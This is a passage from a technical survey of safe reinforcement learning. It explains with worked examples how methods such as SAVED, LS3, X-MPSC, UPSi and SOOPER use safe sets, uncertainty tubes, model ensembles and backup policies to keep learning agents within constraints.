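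*Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to systems whose dynamics the agent has to learn. An ensemble of five neural networks predicts the next state, and another ensemble estimates how long the task will take from that state. Both ensembles start from demonstrations and improve with the agent's own runs.

SAVED represents the safe set by kernel density estimation, which estimates how densely the stored successes cover each part of the state space. It uses the simplest version, a "top-hat" kernel. A state counts as safe if it lies within a distance α of any state from a successful run. Each plan has to meet two conditions:

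- its last state is within α of a past success;
- all its states satisfy the constraint with probability at least β.

The agent checks these conditions by simulating each candidate plan several times with the learned models. It discards the plan if any simulation ends outside the safe set or if too many violate the constraint. The plan can leave the safe set along the way, which lets the agent find faster routes.

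SAVED needs no recorded violations, because the designer supplies a function that checks whether a state satisfies the constraint. All the demonstrations satisfy the constraint. SAVED can also drop very old states from the safe set, in case the current policy can no longer finish the task from them.

SAVED counts states within α of a state from a successful run as safe, but α is chosen by judgement, without proof that those states are safe. In the car example, the first run includes the state "7 m at 2 m/s". The state "7 m at 4 m/s" is only 2 units away, so with α = 2 SAVED would also count it as safe, even though the car is certain to hit the wall from there.

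Thananjeyan and colleagues varied α on a task in which a simulated point had to move around an obstacle. When α was too small, the agent barely explored and often failed to make progress. When α was too large, the agent explored unsafe regions early in training. The number of demonstrations mattered less. The agent sometimes completed the task with 10 demonstrations and did well with 20, and more made learning steadier.

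SAVED did not violate the constraint on any of the four navigation tasks. Without the safe set, the agent succeeded much less often, especially on tasks with obstacles. SAVED also sped up knot-tying on a surgical robot, whose arm had to stay within a 1 cm tube around the demonstrations. The robot tied the knot in over 75% of its first 50 attempts, which took about an hour, but occasionally violated the constraint. After training, it succeeded in all 20 trials, taking about 22 steps on average compared with 34 in the demonstrations. Each experiment had only three repetitions.

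### LS3: a classifier for camera images

Distance is a poor measure of similarity between images. Two pictures of a robot can differ in thousands of pixels because the light changed, but in only a few because the gripper is touching an obstacle. Searching through all the stored successes also takes longer as their number grows. *LS3* (latent space safe sets; Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore trains a classifier to recognise safe states.

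A neural network first compresses each image into a list of 32 numbers, called its encoding. A second network, f, takes the encoding and estimates whether the state belongs to the safe set. Its training target for the state sₜ is

max(1 if sₜ is in the set, γ · f(sₜ₊₁))

where the first term is 0 if sₜ is not in the set, and sₜ₊₁ is the next state in the same run. The second term corrects a bias in the data. A failed run may begin in perfectly good states, and a simple classifier would learn to reject them along with the bad ones. But if the agent moved from sₜ into a safe state, sₜ was probably safe as well. With γ = 0.9, a state one step before the safe set has a target of 0.9, and a state two steps before it has a target of 0.81. On a task where a robot had to push three blocks in turn, LS3 did much worse without this term.

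The target for LS3's classifier has the same form as the safety critic's Bellman equation, because c + (1 − c) · γ · Q equals max(c, γ · Q) when the flag c is 0 or 1. The safety critic propagates high scores backwards from violations, while LS3's classifier propagates them backwards from successes. A state far from any recorded violation or success could therefore get a low score from both, so the critic would allow it and the classifier would reject it.

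LS3 then plans H steps ahead in terms of encodings, using a learned dynamics model:

maximise E[ G(z₁) + … + G(z_H₋₁) + V(z_H) ]

subject to P(z_H is in the safe set) ≥ 1 − δ_S

and P(zᵢ violates the constraint) ≤ δ_C for every i from 0 to H − 1

Here zᵢ is the predicted encoding after i steps, G estimates whether the agent has reached the goal, and V estimates the reward after the plan ends. The first condition requires the plan to end in the safe set, and the second requires it to avoid violations on the way. In the experiments, δ_C was 0.2, so a plan could have up to a 20% estimated chance of a violation at each step.

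The second condition makes LS3 a hybrid. SAVED can apply the designer's check to a predicted position, but a predicted encoding may not correspond to a clear image that anyone could check. LS3 therefore trains another classifier to recognise violations, and this classifier needs examples of them. For the navigation task, Wilcox and colleagues supplied 50 successful runs and 50 runs that hit the obstacle. On the pushing task, the agent violated the constraint more often when they removed the violation classifier and relied on the safe set alone.

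LS3 has no equivalent proof that a valid plan always exists. A state counts as safe if f is above a threshold, which usually starts at 0.8. If no candidate plan ends in such a state, the agent multiplies the threshold by 0.8 and searches again, so the terminal condition is weakest when the agent is furthest from familiar states.

Plan length also affects how far the agent can stray from the safe set. On the pushing task, the agent could hardly improve with one-step plans because it had to stay in or next to the safe set. Long plans let it move so far away that errors in the learned model made the agent unreliable. Plans of three steps worked best. With these settings, LS3 completed its simulated tasks more often than the methods Wilcox and colleagues compared it with, though it did not always have fewer violations.

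### How the safe set collapses

Rosolia and Borrelli's method keeps every past success in the safe set, so a failed run cannot shrink it. LS3's safe set can shrink because its classifier is trained on failures as well as successes.

Quessy, Richardson and East (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, found that this can stop an agent from learning at all. They trained agents with LS3's procedure and varied the number of demonstrations. The tasks were small simulations in which a point had to reach a goal, and the agent saw only an image of 64 by 64 pixels:

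| Task | What the agent must do | What it controls | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimplePointBot | go around a block | velocity | 125 |
| Bottleneck | pass through a pipe between two chambers without hitting the walls | velocity | 50 |
| SimpleVelocityBot | go around a block | acceleration | failed with every number tried |

Below these numbers, the agents on SimplePointBot and Bottleneck earned no reward at all.

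With too few demonstrations, the first policy often misses the goal, and each miss adds a run full of states labelled as outside the safe set. Suppose the agent starts with 25 successful runs and then fails 100 times. All 125 runs pass through the states near the start, but only one in five succeeded, so a simple classifier would give these states a score of about 0.2. The second term in LS3's target can raise the score only if the next states have high scores, but their scores are low for the same reason.

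As the safe set shrinks, the agent can end its plans in fewer places, so it explores less and reaches the goal even less often. The function that estimates future reward shrinks in the same way. After 50 updates on SimplePointBot, the safe set had practically disappeared. The agent expected every move to be unsafe and stayed where it started. Standing still avoids the block, so counting only violations would make this failure look like a success.

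SimpleVelocityBot is harder because a single image does not show how fast the point is moving. A photograph of the braking car would look the same whether or not it was moving slowly enough to stop. Wilcox and colleagues gave LS3 several consecutive images on a task with this problem, but Quessy and colleagues used one at a time.

### Optimistic forgetting

To prevent the collapse, Quessy and colleagues delete recent failures from the training data, a method they call optimistic forgetting. The agent removes its last 25 episodes from its records if their normalised return is below 0.5. The demonstrations stay, so the safe set keeps its original size until the agent starts to succeed.

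With this change, the agent learned SimplePointBot from as few as 25 demonstrations instead of 125. It also learned to reach the goal on SimpleVelocityBot with 125 demonstrations. On SimplePointBot, the safe set grew during training instead of vanishing. Quessy and colleagues did not tune the two settings and expect other values could work better.

Deleting failed episodes risks removing collisions that the violation classifier could have learned from. Quessy and colleagues argue that the deletion makes the learned models more accurate, including the violation classifier. But their learning curves show only reward, so readers can't tell from them whether the agents hit the block more or less often. A more selective method might delete the failures only from the safe set's training data and keep them for the violation classifier and the dynamics model.

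The method also needs some demonstrations that reach the goal. If the agent has none, it has no success to be optimistic about.

### Generating the demonstrations automatically

LS3 needs both kinds of demonstration. In the experiments so far, they came from controllers that the researchers wrote by hand for each task. Quessy and colleagues tried to generate the demonstrations automatically with unsupervised reinforcement learning, in which an agent practises a range of behaviours before it has a task.

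Their agent learned four behaviours, called skills, over 4 million steps. Its reward encouraged it to visit new states, make the skills easy to tell apart, and move towards the goal. The researchers took successful runs from skills that reached the goal reliably enough. To collect violations, they started the agent in random places and kept the runs in which it hit the block.

They compared three sets of 200 demonstrations on SimplePointBot, each half successes and half violations. This time, the agent received its exact position instead of an image. Handwritten controllers produced the whole first set. In the second, a policy trained to approach the goal produced the successes and a handwritten controller produced the violations. The four skills produced the whole third set.

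The agent with the handwritten demonstrations learned fastest. The other two also found good policies but needed more episodes. Their demonstrations reached the goal but did not stop there, which probably made their estimates of its location less precise.

More varied data improved the agent's picture of its surroundings. After 50 episodes of online training, the agent that had started with the third dataset had a larger safe set than the agent that had started with handwritten demonstrations. Quessy and colleagues conclude that uniform demonstrations give an agent a good start but make it harder to expand its exploration safely. Their evidence is maps of what the agents had learned on one simple task. They did not show that the agent with varied data ended up with a better policy or fewer collisions.

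Automatic generation also needs human input, even though it is called "unsupervised". The designers supplied the location of the goal, a bonus for reaching it and a penalty for hitting the block. Without the penalty, the agent got stuck against the block. The agent was also allowed to collide during its 4 million steps of practice, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

The approach may also be hard to extend to larger tasks, which will probably need more skills. Training with 16 or 64 skills took too long even on SimplePointBot. On SimpleVelocityBot, the procedure did not find a useful way to reach the goal in a reasonable time.

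## Certifying actions with an ensemble trained on safe data

SAVED and LS3 each use a single planner both to perform the task and to stay safe. Model predictive safety certification (MPSC) separates these jobs. A policy trained by any reinforcement learning algorithm proposes each action, and a planner checks only whether the agent could still return to safety afterwards. X-MPSC, by Gronauer and colleagues, does this with an ensemble of neural networks initially trained only on safe data.

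### A way back after every action

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, developed the scheme for linear systems, and later work extended it to nonlinear ones. At each time step, the planner solves this problem:

minimise ‖a − v₀‖²

subject to

- z₀ = x
- zₖ₊₁ = f(zₖ, vₖ) for every step k of the plan
- every zₖ and vₖ satisfies the constraints
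- z_N is in the terminal set

Here x is the current state, a is the action the policy proposes, f is the model, and the plan consists of actions v₀ to v_N₋₁ and predicted states z₀ to z_N. The agent executes v₀ and plans again at the next step. If some valid plan starts with a, then v₀ equals a. Otherwise, v₀ is the closest action to a that still lets the agent return to the terminal set.

Suppose the car can brake at up to 2 m/s² and must not pass the 10 m mark, and the terminal set contains every state in which it stands still. The car chooses an action every 0.1 seconds and is now at 5.9 m, moving at 4 m/s. If the policy proposes coasting, no valid plan starts with that action, because after this step the car would be 3.7 m from the 10 m mark and would need 4 m to stop. The planner instead makes the car brake at about 1.5 m/s², so that full braking from the next step on will stop it right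 at the mark.

That plan takes 21 steps. If plans could have only ten steps, the car could never drive faster than about 2 m/s, because it can't stop from a higher speed in one second. If the terminal set also contained slow driving far from the wall, the car could go faster with the same ten steps.

Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, leave the task to reinforcement learning and use the planner only as a filter, because safety often needs a much shorter plan than good performance does. For example, checking that a car can brake in time requires looking only a few seconds ahead, while planning a comfortable drive requires looking further.

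The terminal set must have a controller that can keep the system inside it. If the model is exact, this controller supplies the extra action that the LMPC induction requires after each step, so the agent always has a valid plan.

### Leaving room for error

A learned model is never exact, so the planner surrounds its predicted path with a tube. The tube consists of one region for each future step, which should contain the real state despite model errors and disturbances. Every region must satisfy the constraints, and the last must fit inside the terminal set.

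The tubes would soon become too wide if errors accumulated, so the agent corrects its course as it follows the plan. At step k, it executes vₖ + K(xₖ − zₖ), where xₖ is the real state and the fixed matrix K sets how strongly the agent reacts to deviations.

Suppose that the state is a single number, that each action adds to it, and that each step brings an error of up to 0.1 in either direction. With K = −0.2, the agent removes a fifth of any existing deviation at each step, which leaves a factor of 0.8. The half-width of the tube is then:

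- 0.1 after one step
- 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.18 after two steps
- 0.8 × 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.244 after three steps

If the state must not exceed 1, the planned state at step three must not exceed 0.756. With corrections, the half-width never exceeds 0.5, whereas without them it would be 0.3 at step three and would grow by 0.1 at every further step.

Corrections use up some of the agent's control. The third action may need a correction of up to 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.036, so the planned action has to stay that far inside its limits.

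The uncertainty about where a plan ends also grows with the plan's length. If the terminal set runs from −0.3 to 0.3, the center of a three-step plan's tube must end between −0.056 and 0.056 for the whole tube to fit inside the set. After five steps the tube's half-width is 0.336, so it no longer fits.

For systems with several state variables, Gronauer and colleagues use ellipsoids. An ellipsoid has a centre c and a matrix S that describes its size and shape. It satisfies the linear constraint h · x ≤ d if

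h · c + √(hᵀSh) ≤ d

In the example, this means that the planned state plus the half-width is at most 1. Adding the error of a new step to an ellipsoid usually produces a shape that is not an ellipsoid, so the planner replaces it with a slightly larger ellipsoid.

Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues tested a tube-based filter on a simulated car that had to follow a periodic path along a narrow road. They estimated a linear model and a bound on its error from 30 seconds of driving data. The road extended 1 m to either side of the centre line, and the tube reduced this to 0.87 m for the planned path. The filter kept the car on the road throughout the first 30 episodes, whereas the unfiltered car often left it. The filter made learning slightly slower on average, and the final performance was slightly worse.

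### One tube for each network

Each network in X-MPSC's ensemble predicts the next state and the variance of the random disturbance, so the error each step adds to the tube depends on the state and the action. The planner computes a separate tube for each network using the same sequence of planned actions. A plan is valid only if every tube satisfies the constraints and ends in the terminal set.

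Suppose a second network predicts a state 0.05 higher at step three, with the same half-width of 0.244. The first network's prediction must then be at most 0.706, or the second network's tube would extend past 1.

A bad network can make the agent too cautious, but it can't validate a plan that the others rule out. If a third network wrongly predicted a state 0.8 higher, the first network's prediction would have to stay below −0.044, and the agent would lose most of its room to move. Gronauer and colleagues accept that adding networks makes certification both safer and more restrictive.

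### From backup data to online training

For each task, a backup policy first collects 8,000 samples. The agent uses them to pre-train its policy and the ensemble, and the convex hull of the recorded starting states becomes the first terminal set.

Online training then proceeds in rounds called epochs. At the start of each epoch, the agent retrains the ensemble and the policy on all the data so far. The policy learns partly from short simulated runs generated by the same ensemble. At each time step during the epoch:

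1. The policy proposes an action, which may be unsafe.
2. The planner looks for the closest action with a valid plan.
3. If it finds one, the agent executes the plan's first action. If it finds none, the agent executes the next action of its last valid plan, including the correction for any deviation.
4. The agent records the state, the executed action, the next state and whether the planner found a plan.

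A single failure of the planner can lead to a series of them. After N failures in a row, the old plan has run out. The planner then treats the constraints as soft, meaning it may break them but incurs a high penalty.

The terminal set has to grow, because an agent that must always be able to return to its starting states within N steps can't explore far. At each epoch, the agent computes the convex hull of all the states in which the planner has found a valid plan, and it uses the hull from δ epochs earlier as the terminal set. With δ = 10, states that enter the hull in epoch 30 become permitted endpoints in epoch 40. By then, the ensemble has trained repeatedly on data from that area. Gronauer and colleagues added the delay to keep the planner from exploiting errors in the model.

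### The argument for safety

Gronauer and colleagues argue that the algorithm keeps the agent safe under four assumptions:

- A backup policy exists that never breaks the constraint when it starts in the safe set.
- Every episode starts in the safe set, and the terminal set is part of the safe set. The set of starting states and the terminal set are both convex.
- Disturbances are bounded, and small changes in the state or action cause only proportionately small changes in the next state.
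- The ensemble captures the real motion: at every step of a plan, the real state lies inside at least one network's tube.

They relax the last assumption slightly by also allowing the real state to lie between the tubes. This works because a region defined by linear inequalities contains everything between any two of its points.

The argument is again an induction over time steps. At the start of an episode, the agent is in the safe set, so following the backup policy is a valid plan. Suppose the agent had a valid plan one step ago. If the planner finds a new plan, the agent follows it. If not, the rest of the old plan leads to the terminal set, and from there the backup policy can keep the system safe forever. Gronauer and colleagues present this as the intuition behind their claim and otherwise support the claim with experiments.

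### When the ensemble misses the real motion

The assumption about the ensemble is the hardest to meet. In the one-dimensional example, the two tubes together cover the range from 0.244 below to 0.294 above the first network's prediction. If the planned state is 0.706 and the real system ends up 0.35 higher, it reaches 1.056 and breaks the constraint, even though the plan was valid for both networks.

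The terminal set limits this danger by keeping the agent within N steps of familiar states, but this is not always enough. In the cart-pole task, the agent moves a cart to balance a pole that starts upright and falls over without constant correction. As the terminal set grows, the agent soon reaches angles from which it can't yet rebalance the pole. According to Gronauer and colleagues, collecting the data needed to model such unstable regions is an unsolved problem.

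Some models other than ensembles come with error bounds. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists probabilistic bounds on the predictions of Gaussian processes, which a planner can use to derive a probability of satisfying the constraint. For reinforcement learning with ensembles, it lists an estimate of uncertainty, with safety coming from an added mechanism such as a filter. X-MPSC is such a filter, and because it has no error bound, its safety argument has to assume that the ensemble is accurate.

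X-MPSC's tubes may also be too narrow. In the published formula, each step adds an error ellipsoid with a radius of one standard deviation of the predicted disturbance. If the disturbance is Gaussian, this ellipsoid contains only 39% of outcomes for a system with two state variables, and 9% for one with four. The way the planner combines errors over several steps partly compensates for this, as does using five tubes instead of one, but the tubes aren't sized to achieve any particular probability of containing the outcome.

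### When the terminal set contains unsafe states

The safety argument also holds only if every state in the terminal set is safe. Gronauer and colleagues describe their convex hull as an outer approximation of the safe set, so the hull may include states outside that set. Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues proved that a hull built from past plans is a valid terminal set, but as in LMPC, the proof covers linear systems and not neural networks.

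For example, suppose the road is dry up to the 8 m mark and icy from there to the wall at 10 m. The car brakes at 2 m/s² on the dry part but at 0.1 m/s² on the ice. On one run, it passes the 4 m mark at 4 m/s and stops at 8 m. On another, it creeps onto the ice and stops at 9 m. Every state on both runs is safe, but the hull also contains the state "8 m at 0.8 m/s", which lies on the line between the first run's 4 m state and the second run's stopping point. From there, the car needs 3.2 m to stop on the ice, but the wall is 2 m away.

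A hull can also cover an obstacle, as in the earlier case of two runs that pass a pillar on opposite sides. In X-MPSC, the constraint already has this problem because it is a set of linear inequalities that must all hold. These describe a region without holes, so the designer can't use them to exclude a pillar in the middle of a room. The planner would treat the pillar as free space, and valid plans on both sides of it would make it a permitted endpoint.

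The backup policy is another weak point. It can keep the system safe near the starting states, but the algorithm never checks whether it can do so in states added to the terminal set later. When its old plan runs out, the agent uses the soft constraints instead of switching to the backup policy, and the induction doesn't cover this.

### What the designer supplies

The agent learns from the safe data how the system moves and where it can start. The designer writes the constraint as linear inequalities, H · x ≤ d, with similar limits on the actions. The table shows the state limits for the four test tasks, along with the controllers that collected the data.

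| Task | Limits on the state | Source of the safe data |
|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pendulum | angle between 45° and 375°, limited speed | random actions |
| Balance a pole on a cart | pole within 12° of upright, cart within 2.4 m of the centre | a standard balancing controller |
| Reach a target with a two-joint arm | tip within 0.5 of the base in each direction | a controller that keeps the tip within 0.15 of the base |
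| Fly a drone to a height of 1 m | limited tilt | a controller that flies to the same height |

None of these data show where the limits are. An engineer could reduce the pole's limit from 12° to 6° by changing only a number in the planner, keeping the same data and trained ensemble. For the same change, SQRL would need records with new flags.

The random actions on the pendulum were safe because the motor is too weak for random pushes to swing it above the horizontal. On the drone, the backup controller already flew to the target height, so the ensemble had data from the whole route before online training began. Gronauer and colleagues argue that a crude backup controller takes only a few attempts to design, since it just has to hold the system steady in a small region. Those attempts could cause damage on a real machine.

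Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also plan with an ensemble but don't give the agent the constraint. At each step, a sensor gives their agent, PECTS, a set of nearby states, each labeled safe or unsafe. PECTS uses these labels to learn a barrier function, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones.

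PECTS then discards plans in which this number is expected to fall too fast. For example, if the number is 0.5 and at least 90% of it must remain after each step, the expected value at the next step must be at least 0.45. The agent can therefore learn about an obstacle of any shape without touching it, if its sensor can recognise danger from a distance. PECTS did better than the methods Kaypak and colleagues compared it with, but only in simulation.

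### Ensemble size, delay, horizon and prior model

In simulation, X-MPSC broke the constraints much less often than comparable methods. Gronauer and colleagues also studied which of its settings matter. On the pendulum task, they tried ensembles of 1, 3 and 5 networks, horizons of 5, 7 and 9 steps, and delays of 5, 10 and 20 epochs. They tested each combination with and without a prior model, and ran each of the resulting 54 configurations five times. The prior model consists of equations of motion whose parameters are 20% off, so networks that use it only have to learn a correction to these equations.

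They report the average effect of each setting across all values of the others:

| Change | Effect on violations | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|
| More networks | fewer | no clear effect reported |
| Longer delay | fewer | lower reward |
| Longer horizon | more | faster learning |
| Prior model | about a tenth as many | much higher reward |

A longer horizon here lets the agent move further from the terminal set, into areas where the networks have less data, and gives their errors more steps to build up. This works against the usual safety benefit of looking further ahead.

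The prior model made the largest difference, so X-MPSC works best when an engineer can already describe the system roughly. With a prior model, the agent had no violations on the pendulum, the simplest of the four tasks, and almost none on the drone. However, these averages don't show how the settings affect each other. For example, a long horizon might do no harm when a prior model keeps the predictions accurate.

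Gronauer and colleagues set every entry of the correction matrix K to 0.5 on all tasks, although the right corrections depend on the system. They expect that tuning K for each task would reduce violations further.

### Failed searches and slow searches

The planner failed to find a valid plan on 0% to 2% of time steps, depending on the settings and the run, except on the two-joint arm, where the worst failure rate was about 39%. When planning fails, the agent uses an old plan or softened constraints. Failures happen when the networks disagree or when their tubes grow too wide to fit.

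Planning is also slow. The table gives the average time to solve one planning problem for the pendulum on a single processor core. Unless the table lists a different value, the horizon is 5 steps and the ensemble has 5 networks, each with two layers of 20 neurons.

| Horizon | Time (s) | Neurons per layer | Time (s) | Networks | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 10 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.09 |
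| 5 | 0.68 | 20 | 0.61 | 3 | 0.53 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 40 | 2.1 | 5 | 0.87 |
| 9 | 7.6 | 100 | 26 | 7 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 15 | 180 | 72 | 10 | 1.9 |

In theory, computing time grows with the cube of the horizon and with the cube of the total number of state variables, action variables and constraints. It grows with the square of the number of neurons per layer but only in proportion to the number of networks, so adding networks increases computing time more slowly than increasing any of the other quantities.

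Unlike a simulator, a drone in the air can't pause while the planner works. The simulated drone reports its state 50 times a second, so on a real drone the planner would have 0.02 seconds for each plan. Planning for the much simpler pendulum took more than four times as long, even with a single network.

These computational demands limited the experiments. Gronauer and colleagues used at most 20 neurons per layer and constrained no more than two state variables. The longest horizon they tried on the drone was five steps, or a tenth of a second of flight.

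### Staying where the networks are reliable

Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, argue that X-MPSC does too little to stop the planner from exploiting the ensemble's errors. The planner searches for any sequence of actions whose tubes all fit, and where data is scarce, it can find one that fits only because the networks are wrong.

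The UPSi filter adds the condition that a plan must stay where the ensemble is certain enough. For each state variable, it divides the variance of the random disturbance by the sum of that variance and the variance due to disagreement between the networks. The average of these ratios must exceed a threshold. For example, a disturbance variance of 0.04 and a disagreement variance of 0.01 give a ratio of 0.8. An average of 0.8 would be too low for the pendulum and drone, where the threshold is 0.9, but high enough for the cart-pole, where it is 0.7.

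UPSi also corrects an error in how X-MPSC computes its tubes. X-MPSC treats the model as a straight line near the planned path. Suppose the next state is the square of the current one, and the current state is within 0.2 of 1. The straight-line approximation puts the next state between 0.6 and 1.4, but the true next state can be as high as 1.44. UPSi widens the tube by a bound on this error, which is 0.04 here.

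With these additions, Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the tube contains every possible outcome, as long as the networks are unbiased and don't underestimate the disturbance wherever they count as certain. In a cart-pole test, all 100,000 simulated runs stayed inside the predicted tube. For this test, the researchers had trained the ensemble on plenty of data and supplied the constants that the bound requires.

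The agents that learned tasks with UPSi used a simpler version of it, without the bound or the corrections for deviations, so the proof doesn't apply to them. They still broke the constraints less often than agents with X-MPSC, while earning similar rewards. The table compares how often each planner failed during training and how long it took.

| Task | Failed searches, UPSi | Failed searches, X-MPSC | Seconds per plan, UPSi | Seconds per plan, X-MPSC |
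|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.04% | 0.56% | 0.04–0.10 | 0.25–0.96 |
| Cart-pole | 0.75% | 7.15% | 0.27–1.7 | 0.41–9.1 |
| Drone | 0.42% | 0.65% | 10–26 | 4.7–37 |

The comparison may favour UPSi. Frauenknecht and colleagues tuned UPSi's settings for these experiments but ran X-MPSC with the settings that had worked best in its original paper, where the cart-pole task had a different goal and a narrower angle limit. The two methods also use different solvers, so their planning times are hard to compare. UPSi is fast enough to control the pendulum up to 25 times a second but far too slow for the drone.

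UPSi's terminal set has much the same weakness as X-MPSC's. UPSi fits a convex hull or an ellipsoid to states with valid plans, after removing outliers. Frauenknecht and colleagues say that a person has to check whether the set is cautious enough, and that the backup controller may not work everywhere in the enlarged set. So when an old plan runs out, their agent executes the action its policy proposed, without any check, instead of using the backup controller.

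### Replacing the planner with a learned filter

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) trains a second policy to act as the filter, to avoid solving a planning problem at every step. In each state, this policy outputs a single linear inequality that separates acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, and the agent executes the acceptable action closest to the one proposed.

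The filter learns entirely inside an ensemble model. It earns a reward for every simulated step that is safe and certain, and the run ends with a large penalty as soon as either condition fails. An extra term discourages it from ruling out more actions than necessary. The filter has to pass a test in the model before the agent collects new data with it. Those data then improve the model, so the next filter can be less restrictive.

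Like X-MPSC, the method starts with some initial data and a definition of failure. In simulation, it had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than established safe methods, both on a cart-pole task and on a two-legged walker, which is more complex than the systems X-MPSC handled. But the filter's safety depends on the model's accuracy, and the method has no terminal set to guarantee that the system can return to safety.

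*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the form of the planning problem but uses reinforcement learning to train a fast solver for it, without an explicit model of the system. This filter needs much less computing time per step than conventional predictive filters. The paper also gives a condition that, if met, certifies that the filter will keep the system safe, but the condition does not yet account for uncertainty about the system.

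## Exploring beyond the safe data with a backup policy

X-MPSC lets its agent explore further by gradually enlarging the terminal set, but it has to solve a planning problem at every step. SOOPER, by Wendl and colleagues, needs neither a terminal set nor a planner. Its agent starts with a backup policy that meets the cost limit. At each step, the agent estimates the cost of handing control to that policy, and it may try something new as long as the estimate fits within what remains of the limit.

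### The cost of handing over

An ensemble of neural networks predicts the next state, the reward and the cost. The agent uses these predictions to estimate the cost of taking action a in state s and following the backup policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[Σ γᵗ (c(sₜ, aₜ) + λ · u(sₜ, aₜ))]

Here u measures how much the networks disagree, and λ sets how heavily disagreement counts. The predicted cost c comes from the ensemble's average, and the penalty λ · u allows for errors in that average. Computing the exact worst case would require searching every model consistent with the data, which is intractable. Wendl and colleagues prove that the penalised estimate is at least as high as the worst case if λ is large enough.

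Q resembles a safety critic, but the policy it evaluates never changes, so Q changes only because the ensemble improves.

The agent executes its own policy's action at step t if

C + γᵗ · Q(s, a) < d

where C is the discounted cost so far and d is the budget. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over for the rest of the episode.

Suppose a car has a cost budget of 5, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the car has incurred a cost of 3 by bumping into tyres in the first ten steps. Future costs now count for 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, of their value.

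| Proposed action | Predicted cost | Penalty | Q | C + γᵗQ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a familiar route | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4.4 | allowed |
| Take an untested shortcut | 3 | 4 | 7 | 5.4 | backup policy takes over |
| Take the shortcut after more training | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4.7 | allowed |

The predicted cost of the shortcut is the same both times. The car can take it later because it has since driven nearby, so the networks' predictions of what would happen there now differ less.

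The rule works because each test already includes the cost of handing over to the backup policy at the next step. If the next proposal fails, the agent can still switch to the backup policy without exceeding the cost limit. At the start of an episode, this is true by assumption. The backup policy has to stay in control once it takes over, because Q describes the cost of following it to the end.

As with a safety critic, discounting makes the rule lenient about late damage, so long tasks need a discount factor closer to 1.

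### Simulated practice that stops early

The agent's own policy trains on simulated runs generated by the ensemble, where collisions do no harm. A simulated run ends as soon as the switching rule would hand control to the backup policy. The agent then receives a final reward equal to a cautious estimate of what the backup policy would earn from there.

If the backup policy would earn another 20 in reward and a detour that never triggers the rule would earn 30, the agent learns to take the detour. If the backup policy's route is the best one available, the agent has no incentive to avoid handing over control. Because ending the episode early handles the constraint, a standard unconstrained algorithm can train the policy.

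During simulated runs, the agent also earns a bonus for visiting states where the networks disagree. In real episodes, disagreement makes the switching rule stricter, so the agent seeks out unfamiliar states that the rule still allows it to visit. After each real episode, the agent retrains the ensemble on all the data so far, updates Q and trains its policy again.

Wendl and colleagues tested a version without the early endings on two tasks, swinging up a pole on a cart and driving a simulated race car. This version continued to incur high costs because its training gave the policy no signal of when it would trigger the backup. With the early endings, the agent relied on the backup policy less and less.

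### Two theorems and their assumptions

The safety theorem states that, with high probability, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode of training. As with any CMDP limit on an average, the actual cost of a single episode can still exceed the budget.

Wendl and colleagues also prove a bound on regret, which is the reward the agent loses compared with the best safe policy, added up over all N episodes. The bound is proportional to √N times a factor that depends on how hard the dynamics are to learn. They show that total regret grows more slowly than N, so the average loss per episode approaches zero.

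Both theorems assume that:

- random disturbances are Gaussian and independent from step to step;
- small changes in the state or action cause only small changes in the next state, the reward and the cost, with known limits;
- the dynamics belong to a class of smooth functions with a known bound on their complexity;
- the real dynamics always lie within the learned model's stated margin of error;
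- the backup policy meets the budget under every model that is plausible at the start, and from any state it costs no more than the best safe policy.

The neural-network version does not meet these conditions, because nobody has proved a margin of error for the ensemble and the formula for λ contains constants that are unknown for neural networks. The main proofs also treat the reward and cost functions as known, while the experiments use learned ones. Wendl and colleagues outline an extension to learned costs that adds the cost model's own uncertainty to its predictions, but the extension also needs a reliable margin of error.

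In sensitivity tests on the pole task, higher values of λ kept the agent within its budget more consistently, while lower values earned more reward. The agent also stayed within budget on five tasks when random errors of up to 0.25 disturbed its actions, which ranged from −1 to 1. These errors were not Gaussian, and the backup policies had been trained without them.

Vignola and colleagues argue that methods like SOOPER are often too cautious and need careful tuning of the exploration bonus. Their method replaces the bonus with a minimum amount of uncertainty that each policy must encounter, so the agent gives up reward for exploration only when its most rewarding policy would yield too little information.

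### How far safe exploration can reach

Some smoothness assumption is unavoidable, according to Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*. An agent that stays in a safe region collects data only there, so it can enlarge the region only if those data also provide information about the states outside.

Suppose a car has measured a braking deceleration of 2 m/s² on the first 5 m of a road. If its designer knows that this value changes by at most 0.1 m/s² per metre, then the deceleration at the 8 m mark must be at least 1.7 m/s². Without such a limit, the road could turn to ice just past the 5 m mark, and driving on the first 5 m would not reveal this.

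Safe equilibrium exploration (SEE) starts with a model that lists every possible next state for each action. SEE finds the largest region that is safe under all these possibilities, collects data there, rules out possibilities that contradict the data, and repeats. Exploration ends when the region can no longer grow and the data can no longer improve the model. This final region may be smaller than the true safe set.

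SEE reached this point within a few rounds on classic control tasks, without violating the constraint. Its designer supplies the initial model and a formula for the constraint. The method assumes the system has no random disturbances.

### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

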